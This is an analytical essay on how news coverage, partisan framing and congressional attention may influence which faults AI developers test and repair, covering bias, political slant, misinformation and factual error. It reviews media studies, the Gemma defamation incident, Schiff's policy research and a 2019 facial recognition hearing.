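# How political framing of AI failures steers what developers measure and fix

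## How a public worry can become a test

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, test them for faults and publish some of the results. Politicians, journalists and campaigners describe the same faults in their own terms. Since the late 2010s they have warned, at different times, of AI that discriminates, spreads falsehoods during elections, leans left or gets things wrong. Each description implies who is at fault and what the company should do. Shifts in public attention may have changed what developers test and repair. But developers might have built much the same tests anyway, because customers or lawyers wanted them or because the old tests had become too easy.

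### One false answer, four descriptions

In a hypothetical case, a voter asks a chatbot whether Dana Reyes, a candidate for state senate, has a criminal record. The chatbot replies that Reyes has a 2014 fraud conviction and links to a newspaper story about it. Reyes has no conviction, and the newspaper never ran the story.

Some people will call this demographic bias, which means that a model works worse for groups defined by traits such as race or sex, stereotypes them or treats them unfairly. Perhaps the model falsely attributes crimes more often to people with Hispanic surnames. Reyes's party may call it political slant, which means that a model's answers treat opposing political views unequally. An election official will more likely worry about misinformation, which is false or misleading content that spreads among people, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. An engineer will see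 a factual error, a false statement that a model presents as true, which the industry usually calls a hallucination. Factual errors are one form of unreliability, which means that a system fails to do the job people buy or use it for, no matter who is affected.

All of these can be true of the same answer, but they lead to different work, and a model that passes the test for one can still fail badly on another.

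| Description | Test | Repair | What a model could still do after passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic bias | Ask about candidates whose names suggest different groups; compare how often the model invents a crime | Rebalance the training data, or train until the rates match | Invent crimes for every group at the same rate |
| Political slant | Ask matched questions about candidates of both parties; compare the answers | Train for equal treatment | Defame both parties equally |
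| Misinformation | Ask election questions, and ask for false stories about candidates; count the falsehoods | Refuse, or send the voter to an official source | Invent a conviction for a private citizen |
| Unreliability (here, factual error) | Ask questions with known answers; count right, wrong and declined | Train the model to admit ignorance, or connect it to a search engine | Err rarely, but mostly about one group or party |

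In October 2025, someone asked Gemma, a Google model that developers can download and build into their own products, whether Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had ever been accused of rape. Gemma produced a false story about a state trooper, with links that led to error pages or unrelated articles. At a Senate hearing the day before Blackburn wrote to Google, a company executive had responded to a complaint about a similar fabrication by saying that hallucinations were a known issue. Blackburn (2025) rejected that term in her letter, calling the answer defamation and part of a consistent pattern of bias against conservatives. She asked what Google had done to find and remove political bias in training and evaluation, and which filters against libel had failed. Both of her examples concerned conservatives, so without matched questions about liberals, a reader cannot tell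 whether the model is politically biased or fabricates crimes regardless of a person's politics.

The OECD's *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025), a machine-written entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, lists the concerns as misinformation and reputational harm. Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers. Google said that non-developers had been asking factual questions of a model meant for developers, according to Outlook Business's *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*. If the problem was who was using the model, removing it from the website was a sensible remedy.

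### Framing, salience and agenda-setting

Communication scholars call such a description a frame. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy, though a frame need not do all four. He illustrated this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose subjects chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 percent preferred it. Entman concluded that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes. He also warned that finding a frame in a text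 does not prove that it influenced the audience.

Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar complain that scholars have since applied "framing" to so many kinds of media effect that the term explains almost nothing. Most of this complaint doesn't apply if "framing" means only describing the same output in two ways, each with a different remedy.

Agenda-setting is the process by which attention in one arena, such as the news, changes which issues another arena takes up. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the founding study, on the 1968 US presidential campaign, in 1972. They asked voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the most important issues and compared the answers with news coverage. They argued that readers learn about an issue from the news and also judge its importance by the length and position of the stories, even if no editor intends this. A match between coverage and opinion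 doesn't show which influenced the other, so researchers often compare polls with news from the preceding weeks. They call an issue's prominence in news, public opinion or politics at a given time its salience. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the field later extended from issues to the attributes of issues, which brought it closer to framing. News coverage may lead a congressional committee to take up chatbots, and may also determine whether the committee asks about race, party or accuracy.

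An issue can be salient without being political. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, take three conditions for politicisation from earlier political science: polarised positions, intense coverage, and a public that finds the issue relevant. Chatbots that invent court cases get plenty of coverage, but positions on them aren't polarised, because nobody argues in their favour.

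### Evaluations, benchmarks and system cards

An evaluation is a systematic test of how an AI system behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), for example, includes questions whose text leaves the answer open, and it penalises a model that relies on a stereotype to answer them. Developers run first-party evaluations on their own systems, while outsiders run third-party evaluations.

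Turning a worry into an evaluation requires many choices. OpenAI's principle is that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction, which no one can score as it stands. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents the result of OpenAI's months of work to turn that principle into "a measurable signal". The Decoder describes the test as about 500 prompts on 100 political and cultural topics, worded along a range from liberal to conservative. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses another definition, which is that the model should treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. A chatbot that volunteered its opinions as readily to both sides might count as even-handed under Anthropic's definition, but OpenAI treats personal opinions as a form of bias. Tests of this size usually rely on an automated grader, a language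 model that scores another model's answers, so someone has to write the definition precisely enough for a machine to apply.

Developers report results like these in a system card (also called a model card), which they publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The card for one 2026 Anthropic release is more than 200 pages long, according to a review titled *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. In a June 2026 card, Anthropic put political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity in separate subsections under the heading of bias and integrity. The next month, it introduced a set of election tests that run over several turns of conversation.

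### Testing, publishing and fixing

A system card records what a developer chose to publish, but readers easily mistake it for a record of what the developer tested, or even fixed.

Cards leave out much of the testing that developers do. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those in industry said that their own safety evaluations didn't use published benchmarks and relied instead on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. If a card omits a topic, the company may never have examined it, or may have examined it without reporting the results. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) heard something like the second case in one of their ten interviews with model developers for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* A participant from a for-profit company said that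 it considered bias "to a reasonable extent" but that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". If that is typical, published results on demographic bias could decline faster than the testing itself.

Withdrawing a product does not repair the model behind it. In November 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office released a follow-up letter on Gemma in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). Developers had already copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, into hundreds of applications, so removing it from one website did not fix the fault. Blackburn added that Google's flagship model, Gemini, did not invent a crime when asked the same question, and took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the problem. One question to one model is weak evidence for that claim, but she was right to distinguish withdrawal from repair.

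### From attention to repair

If public worry does shape tests, it probably does so through several groups acting in turn. News coverage draws attention to a fault. Lawmakers hold hearings and write letters. Agencies write rules or purchasing terms, and funders pay for research on the fault. Developers and academics then build tests, either to comply with the rules or because funding is available. Finally, a training team changes the model to improve its score. The process can stop at any step, for example if no rule follows a hearing or if developers don't fix a fault that a test reveals.

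*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps how developers, evaluators, consumers, regulators, funders and the media interact. In this account, regulators cannot observe a model's abilities directly, so they act on public scores, incident reports and news coverage. Funders weigh media sentiment and past incidents along with scores and sales. These links make the chain from public worry to test plausible but don't confirm it, because Dave and colleagues built them into their simulation and offer its output as hypotheses for others to check.

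Real cases also skip steps. Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio within days of a senator's letter, with no new rule in between. Companies can also influence the tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) formally models a firm that spends effort shifting a benchmark's weights towards the items on which it does well. The firm's incentive to do this grows with the stakes attached to the score and with how easily private interests can sway the design. The proof concerns incentives and doesn't draw on any firm's actual conduct, but it implies that political attention, by raising the stakes, gives companies more reason to influence how the test is written.

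### Other reasons for a new test

Customer demand is the most obvious rival explanation. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another participant said that business customers focus on toxic output because corporate risk management already covers it, whereas bias and unequal performance affect reputation less. Customer demand is not fully separate from politics, though, because buyers also follow the news.

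Legal risk is also hard to separate from political pressure. People could sue for defamation and discrimination long before chatbots existed, so a company might test for false criminal accusations in a chatbot's output even if no senator had raised the issue. But a law that legislators pass after a scandal is a result of political attention.

Some faults are also much easier to measure than others. A test of factual error can use questions with settled answers. But a benchmark developer told Li and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm in mental-health conversations, and that his team needed group training sessions and several rounds of labelling. An interviewee in the study by Reuel and colleagues said that sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets more attention than other social impacts partly because it is easier to measure. If ease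 of measurement were the main influence on what developers test, tests would cluster around checkable answers regardless of news coverage.

Researchers have interests of their own. *VERA-MH* (2026), an evaluation of mental-health chatbots, acknowledges that benchmarks can bring publicity and funding, especially when a company releases one together with a new model that tops it. One person Li and colleagues interviewed likewise saw corporate safety benchmarks as part of public relations. Researchers who want attention will tend to pick subjects already in the news, so this motive is again hard to separate from salience.

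Tests also become less useful as they age. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its observed ceiling and their scores no longer differ reliably. They calculate a ratio, R, by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. For example, if the best score is 92 percent, the fifth-best is 90 percent, and the standard error of the gap is 4 points, then R is 0.5 and the index is about 0.78. This is above the 0.7 threshold for high saturation, which 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined reached.

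Developers can want a new test for reasons unrelated to politics, such as when models have saturated the old one or gained abilities that nobody has tested. Neither reason determines what the new test will measure. A saturated test of demographic bias could be replaced by a harder test of demographic bias. If a test of political slant replaced it instead, the change of subject would still need an explanation.

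### What would count as influence

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is more useful for ruling out causes than for establishing them. OpenAI published its test of political bias on 9 October 2025, twenty days before the hearing at which Blackburn raised Gemma's fabrications, so the hearing cannot have prompted it. Anthropic published its test on 13 November, two weeks after her letter to Google, but developing a new method and producing results for six models probably took longer than that. Earlier political attention might have prompted both tests.

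A stronger design compares faults that drew attention with faults that did not, or companies that critics named with companies they did not. If tests for an ignored fault multiply as fast as tests for one that drew attention, the attention probably had little effect. For a fair comparison, the two faults should be about equally easy to measure and equally important to customers, which is hard to arrange.

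Developers' stated reasons for building a test are useful evidence if one considers where they were given. OpenAI gave user trust as its motive in its announcement, but a company is unlikely to say publicly that it built a test to placate politicians. Anonymous interviews therefore deserve more weight, though ten is a small sample and an employee may not know why the company acted.

The pattern of repairs is also evidence of whether a metric drives the work. If it does, the fault it measures should shrink while neighbouring faults it misses persist, whereas general technical progress would tend to shrink them together. A developer's own score is weak evidence here if the developer also trained towards it, as Anthropic does with even-handedness, so an outsider's test with fresh questions is stronger evidence. In the invented case, a developer that answered only the charge of slant might release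 a model that treated Dana Reyes and her opponent exactly alike, so the outsider would want to check whether it still made up convictions for both.

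## What news coverage emphasised

News articles about AI ethics, including discrimination, became more common in the late 2010s, and warnings about fraud and other abuses became more common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But journalists also kept reporting that AI didn't work very well, so coverage did not move in order from bias to misinformation to unreliability. In all three studies whose coders counted poor performance separately, it came up more often than bias.

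The evidence comes from content analyses, in which researchers collect articles, sort them into categories by fixed rules and count the articles in each. Six of these studies together cover 2009 to October 2024. They differ in which outlets they cover and, more problematically, in which categories they include.

### Before ChatGPT

For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), Chuan, Tsai and Cho searched for the words "artificial intelligence" in five US newspapers from January 2009 to mid-September 2018: the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times, USA Today and the New York Post. They sampled 399 of the 2,485 articles they found, in proportion to the number from each paper and each year. The New York Times therefore dominates the sample, and more than four-fifths of the articles date from 2016 or later. Three graduate students coded the topics,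 benefits and risks in each article.

Just over half of the articles mentioned a benefit of AI and just under half mentioned a risk. The most common risks included shortcomings of the technology, job losses and threats to privacy. Embedded bias had its own category but was not among the most common risks, and misinformation had no category. Coverage of ethics, a broader topic, changed most sharply, rising from 8.1 percent of articles in 2017 to 26.8 percent in 2018. The sample was small, so this was a rise from about 10 articles to about 38. Not all of the ethics articles concerned bias; one described the use of AI against the wildlife trade. Chuan and colleagues complain that most raised ethical questions without going into any of them.

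Bias is more prominent in an automated analysis of 3,098 articles published in the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo between January 2010 and May 2021. The researchers first read 180 articles and compiled dictionaries of phrases that signal particular risks. Software then searched every article for four risks: data bias, surveillance, cyber-crime or cyber-war, and "information disorder", which includes fake news, deepfakes and social media bots. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one. Data bias came up most often and information disorder least. The tone also became more critical over the decade, and the number of articles mainly about governing AI rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. But the researchers did not compile a dictionary for AI that fails at its job, so the ranking doesn't show whether bias received more coverage than that kind of failure.

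*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in which AI was a central topic. The articles came from the year ending 30 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. Three graduate students coded them on 40 variables. Their agreement was generally above 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when coders agree perfectly. Shortcomings of AI were mentioned in 53 percent of the articles, bias, marginalisation or inequality in 25 percent, and fake news or deepfakes in 9 percent.

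The first figure should be read with care because a passing remark could put an article in that group. Vicsek and colleagues cite a New York Times writer who called current systems "clunky and erratic at times". Other articles were entirely about failure, such as one from July 2021 that presented the fate of Watson, IBM's heavily promoted AI system, as a lesson in hype. The coverage was not hostile overall. Slightly more articles, 57 percent, described AI that worked well, and some described both successes and failures. Still, contrary to how people usually remember the press of those years, rhetoric about AI falling short of its promises was more common than grand claims for it.

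The three newspapers ran few articles about AI before 2016. The number rose until 2019, then fell, and jumped in 2023. The rise in ethics coverage that Chuan and colleagues found therefore came while AI coverage as a whole was growing, whereas the complaints about shortcomings in 2021 and 2022 came after it had shrunk. Complaints about unreliability can evidently make up a large share of AI coverage even when there is little of it.

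### After ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. The articles cover the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The study uses "frame" in a linguistic sense, different from Entman's, to mean the type of situation that a word evokes, along with its usual participants. The verb "warn", for instance, evokes a Warning, which has a speaker and a topic. Software labelled the frames in 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and the researchers picked out the frames related to danger.

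The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, but the growth in volume matters more. The sites went from publishing 132 articles a month to 842, so the monthly number with a danger frame rose from about 50 to about 377. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in the sample appeared before the release. Someone who read only AI news would have noticed a moderate change in tone, while an ordinary reader would have gone from seldom seeing the subject to seeing it often.

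Two annotators read 200 of the danger sentences from each period to identify what the danger was. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase came from particular abuses, such as AI-assisted fraud, and much of the rest came from threats that journalists left vague. Most of the abuses depend on AI that works well, since a chatbot that writes badly is of little use for fraud.

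One danger frame, Predicament, clearly declined. The word "problem" triggers it in most cases, but AI was seldom part of the predicament in these sentences, so the decline is weak evidence that stories about faulty AI became less common. Ryazanov and colleagues could not explain the change.

The best figures for the next two years come from the six-country study by Allaham and colleagues, discussed in the previous section. They gathered 12,385 articles that reported some harm from AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to summarise the harms in each article and sort each harm into one of seven categories. As a check, they compared the model's results with 300 harms they had sorted by hand. The model scored 0.90 on F1, a measure with a maximum of 1 that drops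 when a model misses correct cases or includes wrong ones.

Among the 7,983 US articles, 20.2 percent reported discrimination or toxic content, 20.1 percent reported failures, limitations or safety problems of AI systems, and 19.5 percent reported misinformation. Economic and environmental harm (37.4 percent) and malicious use (31.1 percent) were more common. The order varies by country. In Australia, misinformation appeared in 21.9 percent of articles and system failures in 14.4 percent. The first three categories resemble bias, unreliability and misinformation, but a comparison of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets shows that none of them matches its label.

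### Left and right

Allaham and colleagues divided the US outlets into five groups using Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. The discrimination and toxicity category accounted for 36.1 percent of articles from outlets on the right, compared with 24.9 percent from those on the left.

The "bias" category in news coverage includes both demographic bias and political slant. Outlets on the right complained that Google's Gemini had depicted the founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's answers favoured leftists. They also reported that moderation software flagged negative comments about women as hateful more readily than the same comments about men. Outlets on the left reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on the arrest of a woman, eight months pregnant, whom facial recognition software had wrongly identified as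 a carjacking suspect. A developer who knew only that "bias" was in the news could not tell which of the two to test for.

Malicious use was also a greater concern on the right, at 43.1 percent of articles against 36.2 percent on the left, and again each side mostly feared misuse by the other. Articles on the right described government use of AI to suppress conservative views, while those on the left described AI that spread far-right propaganda and baseless claims of voter fraud. Economic and environmental harm was a greater concern on the left, at 36.7 percent against 25.7 percent on the right. Misinformation received similar attention on the right (20.8 percent) and the left (21.6 percent), and some outlets on each side said that AI-generated falsehoods threatened elections or democracy. On system failures, outlets on the left wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while those on the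 right wrote about human extinction.

The groups behind these percentages are uneven in size. The group on the right contains only about 460 articles, and 354 of them came from three sites, Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller. The examples of partisan language come from an exploratory reading, so they show that both kinds of complaint exist but not how often each occurs.

In a larger study with a similar method, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, the same three researchers (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles that reported harms, from 27 countries. Outlets towards either political extreme reported more harms than those in the centre. Outlets on the right wrote more about existential risk than those on the left (9.1 against 6.8 percent) and less about the environment (0.7 against 2.4 percent). In North America, right-leaning outlets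 also wrote more about legal and rights-related harms, which include discrimination and limits on free expression. This finding agrees with the six-country result but only weakly confirms it, because both studies draw on the same news database for the same months and probably share many articles.

Political leaning predicts coverage less well among the large newspapers. In the sample that Vicsek and colleagues coded, half of the Washington Post's articles focused mainly on the drawbacks of AI, as did 43 percent of the New York Times's and 27 percent of the Wall Street Journal's. This fits the usual view of the first two as left-leaning and the Journal as more conservative, although the Journal's interest in business could explain its lower share equally well. But the two left-leaning papers stressed different faults, with the Post writing more about power, regulation and ethics, and the Times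 more about technical shortcomings.

The evidence for a political split in British AI coverage is mixed. J. Scott Brennen reported in 2018 that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. Allaham and colleagues note that a later analysis of British headlines about ChatGPT and AI found no strong polarisation.

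### Where unreliability went

Two of the six studies, one by Chuan and colleagues and one by Vicsek and colleagues, code unreliability as a separate category and report the result. The 27-country study also had categories for unreliability, but its main findings don't include them.

GPT-4o extracted 47,731 harms from the articles in that study, and two researchers sorted 1,060 of these by hand. They put 54 under information risks (hallucinations and other inaccurate or poor-quality output), 20 under performance risks (limitations and malfunctions), and 37 under discrimination and bias. The first two categories, which both concern unreliability, together contained twice as many harms as the third.

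The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the same harms to test whether they could trust it with the rest. It recovered only 56 percent of the information risks and 49 percent of the system and operational risks, the broader group to which they had assigned performance failures. Allaham and colleagues kept only the six categories in which the model recovered at least 70 percent. Their main results therefore include a figure for discrimination, which 13.0 percent of articles covered, but none for hallucinations or malfunctions. It was reasonable to leave out numbers they couldn't trust, but someone who reads only those results will conclude that the world's press worried about discrimination and hardly noticed that AI makes mistakes.

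The six-country study split unreliability between two categories. The researchers took their seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The repository places accidental false statements by AI systems under misinformation, and deliberate disinformation campaigns under malicious use. The chatbot's invented conviction for Dana Reyes would therefore count as misinformation even if only one voter saw it and told nobody. Other failures go into a category that also holds AI systems that pursue their own goals, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and the welfare of AI itself. As a result, the 20.1 percent of US articles in that category include some about broken chatbots and some about human extinction.

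Such broad categories may be attractive because language models can apply them more accurately. GPT-4o achieved an F1 of 0.90 with the seven broad categories but only 0.60 in the 27-country study, which required finer distinctions. As more researchers use language models to categorise text, they will be tempted to choose categories the models can apply, whether or not those categories suit the research question.

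| Study | Where bias goes | Where misinformation goes | Where unreliability goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chuan and colleagues | Embedded bias | No category; misuse is the nearest | Shortcomings |
| Automated study of four outlets | Data bias | Information disorder | No category |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Bias, marginalisation and inequality | Fake news and deepfakes | Shortcomings |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | No category; danger in general | No category; danger in general | No category; danger in general |
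| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | With toxic content and political slant | Accidental falsehoods here, deliberate ones under malicious use | Factual errors under misinformation, the rest with rogue AI |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | Within legal and rights-related harms | Within societal harms | Hand-coded, then left out of the main results |

In the 208 newspaper articles from 2021 and 2022, shortcomings were the most common cost, at 53 percent, followed by worries about power, regulation and oversight at 27 percent and bias at 25 percent. If Vicsek and colleagues had not coded shortcomings, the same articles would have made the press appear preoccupied with governance and discrimination.

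Studies of news coverage that have no category for unreliability would also distort accounts of what developers did next. Suppose companies published many more tests of factual error from 2023 on. A historian who relied on those studies would see no earlier press attention to the problem and would credit customers or engineers with the change. But newspapers had been complaining about AI's shortcomings for years. That doesn't prove the complaints had any effect, but it means a historian can't dismiss press influence by claiming that there were no complaints.

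### Reading the studies together

The available percentages don't show whether journalists' interest in bias changed over time. Bias appeared in 25 percent of the elite newspaper articles from 2021 and 2022 and in about 20 percent of the US articles from 2022 to 2024, but these figures were measured differently. The first is a share of articles mainly about AI in three prestigious newspapers. The second is a share of articles that report a harm, drawn from 69 outlets whose articles a program could download without meeting a paywall, and it also counts complaints about "woke" chatbots. These differences could make the second figure higher or lower than the first even if journalists' interest in bias stayed the same.

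Comparisons within a single study are safer, because the categories stay fixed. They support the claims that ethics coverage rose between 2017 and 2018, that criticism of AI grew over the 2010s, and that talk of danger increased after ChatGPT. None of the six studies tracks bias, misinformation and unreliability with the same categories before and after ChatGPT, which would be needed to tell whether the balance of coverage among them changed. The most recent articles in the studies date from October 2024, so they can't show whether the 2025 disputes over political bias, including Senator Blackburn's complaint about Gemma, changed that balance.

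News coverage is also a poor measure of public opinion. Chuan and colleagues cite a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which Americans were more worried than enthusiastic about machines that could do many human jobs, but the newspapers in their own sample mentioned benefits somewhat more often than risks. In the later newspaper study, only five of the 208 articles from 2021 and 2022 mentioned massive job losses, which doesn't show that the public had stopped worrying about them. General questions about concern over AI don't distinguish between worries that it is unfair, misleading or unreliable. A useful survey would need separate questions about each, worded so that they don't overlap.

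Companies also help shape the news. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen cites British research led by Brennen in 2018, which found that nearly 60 percent of articles centred on the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. In the US newspaper articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded, tone varied with the sources quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71 percent stressed its benefits, compared with 12 percent of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Politicians appeared in 35 of the 208 articles, and most of those articles stressed drawbacks.

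When coverage and testing rise together, a product launch may have caused both. ChatGPT gave journalists a subject their readers could try, and it gave developers millions of users who could find its mistakes. A scandal can have the same effect. The 2018 audit of face-analysis software gave journalists a story about bias and companies a set of error rates to check. One would expect more articles and more tests after November 2022 even if nobody at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had read the news.

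## What lawmakers asked about

Mentions of AI in the US congressional record more than tripled in the 2019–2020 Congress compared with the one before, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021). Ethics took up a growing share of the discussion, but federal agencies seldom turned this into specific plans. One of the most specific requests about testing concerned face analysis rather than chatbots, and it came from a researcher who had already measured the fault herself.

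### From public attention to Congress

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, the political scientist Daniel Schiff (2024) tested whether Congress follows the public's attention to AI. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mention artificial intelligence, all from 2017 to 2019. He searched them for keywords that signal three frames. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, and the competition frame presents it as a contest with other countries, above all China. The ethics frame covers inequality, racial and gender bias, transparency, human rights and safety. A message could fit more than one frame.

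If interest in AI is rising everywhere, any two groups' weekly counts will rise together, even if neither influences the other. Schiff used two methods that allow for this. The first regresses one group's weekly count on another's in the same week, with an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model to account for momentum carried over from earlier weeks. The second, vector autoregression, predicts each group's count from all three groups' counts in the previous two weeks, so it gives a better idea of which group moved first.

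The first method showed that members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI than their usual 6.7 a week, a 22 percent increase, when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation. An equivalent rise in congressional tweeting came with only 2.4 percent more public tweets. The second method also suggested that Congress followed the public, with public tweets explaining 9 to 10 percent of the variation in congressional attention. The results differed by frame. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the two series were unrelated. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

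| Frame | Increase in congressional tweets when the public tweets more | Increase when the New York Times publishes more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All AI messages | 22.4% (p = 0.003) | 13.1% (p = 0.024) |
| Innovation | 20.2% (p = 0.015) | 18.0% (p = 0.012) |
| Ethics | 13.1% (p = 0.149) | 13.6% (p = 0.079) |
| Competition | 3.7% (p = 0.733) | 3.7% (p = 0.736) |

Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but has no special influence on ethics. The evidence for the ethics conclusion is weak. The Times's estimated effect is slightly larger on ethics tweets than on all AI tweets, but only the effect on all AI tweets is statistically significant. Members of Congress posted only about two ethics tweets a week, so a real effect could easily go undetected. Schiff acknowledges that the public may have some influence on ethics.

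The ethics frame went from almost none of the AI tweets by members of Congress to about half in three years, while its share of public tweets rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. People who tweet with #AI are probably keener on the technology than most voters, so they are a poor guide to what constituents were telling their representatives. Newspapers may have contributed to Congress's growing interest in ethics. The ethics frame appeared in about 70 percent of the Times articles at the start of the period and more than 90 percent at the end, although a single keyword in a long article was enough to count. Chuan and colleagues, whose coders read the articles, found ethics coverage far less often.

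Schiff's models also leave out scandals, which could prompt both the public and Congress to tweet in the same week. And because the ethics frame combines bias with safety and many other topics, the study can't show whether lawmakers changed how they described AI's faults.

### Ethics in the introduction, innovation in the plan

Tweeting about ethics commits a politician to very little. An earlier study, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023), examined 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed as key to its AI strategy. Most came from executive agencies. Schiff coded more than 4,100 paragraphs for the problems they raised, the solutions they proposed and the events they cited. He coded them alone, so we don't know whether a second coder would have agreed.

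Ethics appeared in 57 of the documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. Agencies tended to raise ethics in introductions and mission statements and say less about it in the details. Fairness and bias came up in 41 documents, often as one item in a long list. Fairness, bias, inequality, civil rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values together made up only about 16 percent of all mentions of problems. More than half of the proposed solutions involved cooperation, research and adoption, access to data, or training for workers.

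Schiff offers three explanations, all tentative. Some proposals, such as redistributing wealth, went further than US policymakers would accept. Agencies also kept to what they already knew how to do. A road safety agency can work on crashes and cybersecurity in self-driving cars, but has no obvious way to address inequality. The third explanation is technical. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency responsible for measurement standards, reported broad agreement that AI standards should take account of ethics, but added that "it is not clear how that should be done". An agency that doesn't know how to measure a fault will struggle to require a test for it, however much attention the fault receives.

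Reliability entered policy more easily. Schiff classes performance and reliability as a traditional concern of innovation policy, and fairness as part of a newer, more socially minded approach. An agency that wants people to adopt AI has reason to care whether it works, even without press criticism. Some agencies justified work on fairness in the same way. The Commerce Department, for example, warned that suspicions of bias might slow the adoption of AI, so a plan to promote AI could also lead to tests for bias.

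Only 10 documents mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster, while 40 mentioned more traditional events, such as technical advances or military developments. Journalists had by then reported widely on biased face recognition and sexist hiring software. Those stories may have changed what developers tested, but probably not through these documents. Schiff doesn't dismiss the agencies' more technical approach, suggesting that when engineers treat privacy or safety as routine work, they may be putting an ethical concern into practice.

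### What a hearing record contains

Congressional hearings are a better place to look for demands on developers, because lawmakers can question companies and their critics in public. A transcript shows whom a committee heard, what members asked and what witnesses wanted, but not what developers did next. A company may ignore a request, or may have begun the work before anyone asked for it.

Members of Congress also ask questions for reasons other than wanting the answers. Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024), who collected more than 32,000 hearing transcripts in *CoCoHD*, describe how television and the internet turned hearings into political theatre for a remote audience. They also note that committees don't have to publish transcripts, and can take months or years when they do. They found no transcripts of House Energy and Commerce Committee hearings for 2021 and 2022, because staff had prioritized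 video during the pandemic. A researcher who counted transcripts could wrongly conclude from such a backlog that lawmakers had lost interest.

### Face recognition and deepfakes in 2019

On 22 May 2019, the House Oversight Committee heard from five witnesses, none from a technology company, at its hearing *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). One was Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who had tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Amazon that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. She testified that the error rate was no more than 1 percent for lighter-skinned men but, in the worst case, above 30 percent for darker-skinned women.

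Buolamwini blamed the data that companies and agencies used for testing. One NIST data set was 75 percent male and 80 percent lighter-skinned. If skin type and sex were unrelated in such a set, darker-skinned women would make up only 5 percent of the faces. A system that failed on 30 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else would have an overall error rate of about 2.5 percent, which looks acceptable. She asked NIST to update its benchmarks and publish their demographic make-up. She also wanted a moratorium on police use until there was scientific evidence that the technology was mature, but said that research had not yet established what thresholds the technology should meet.

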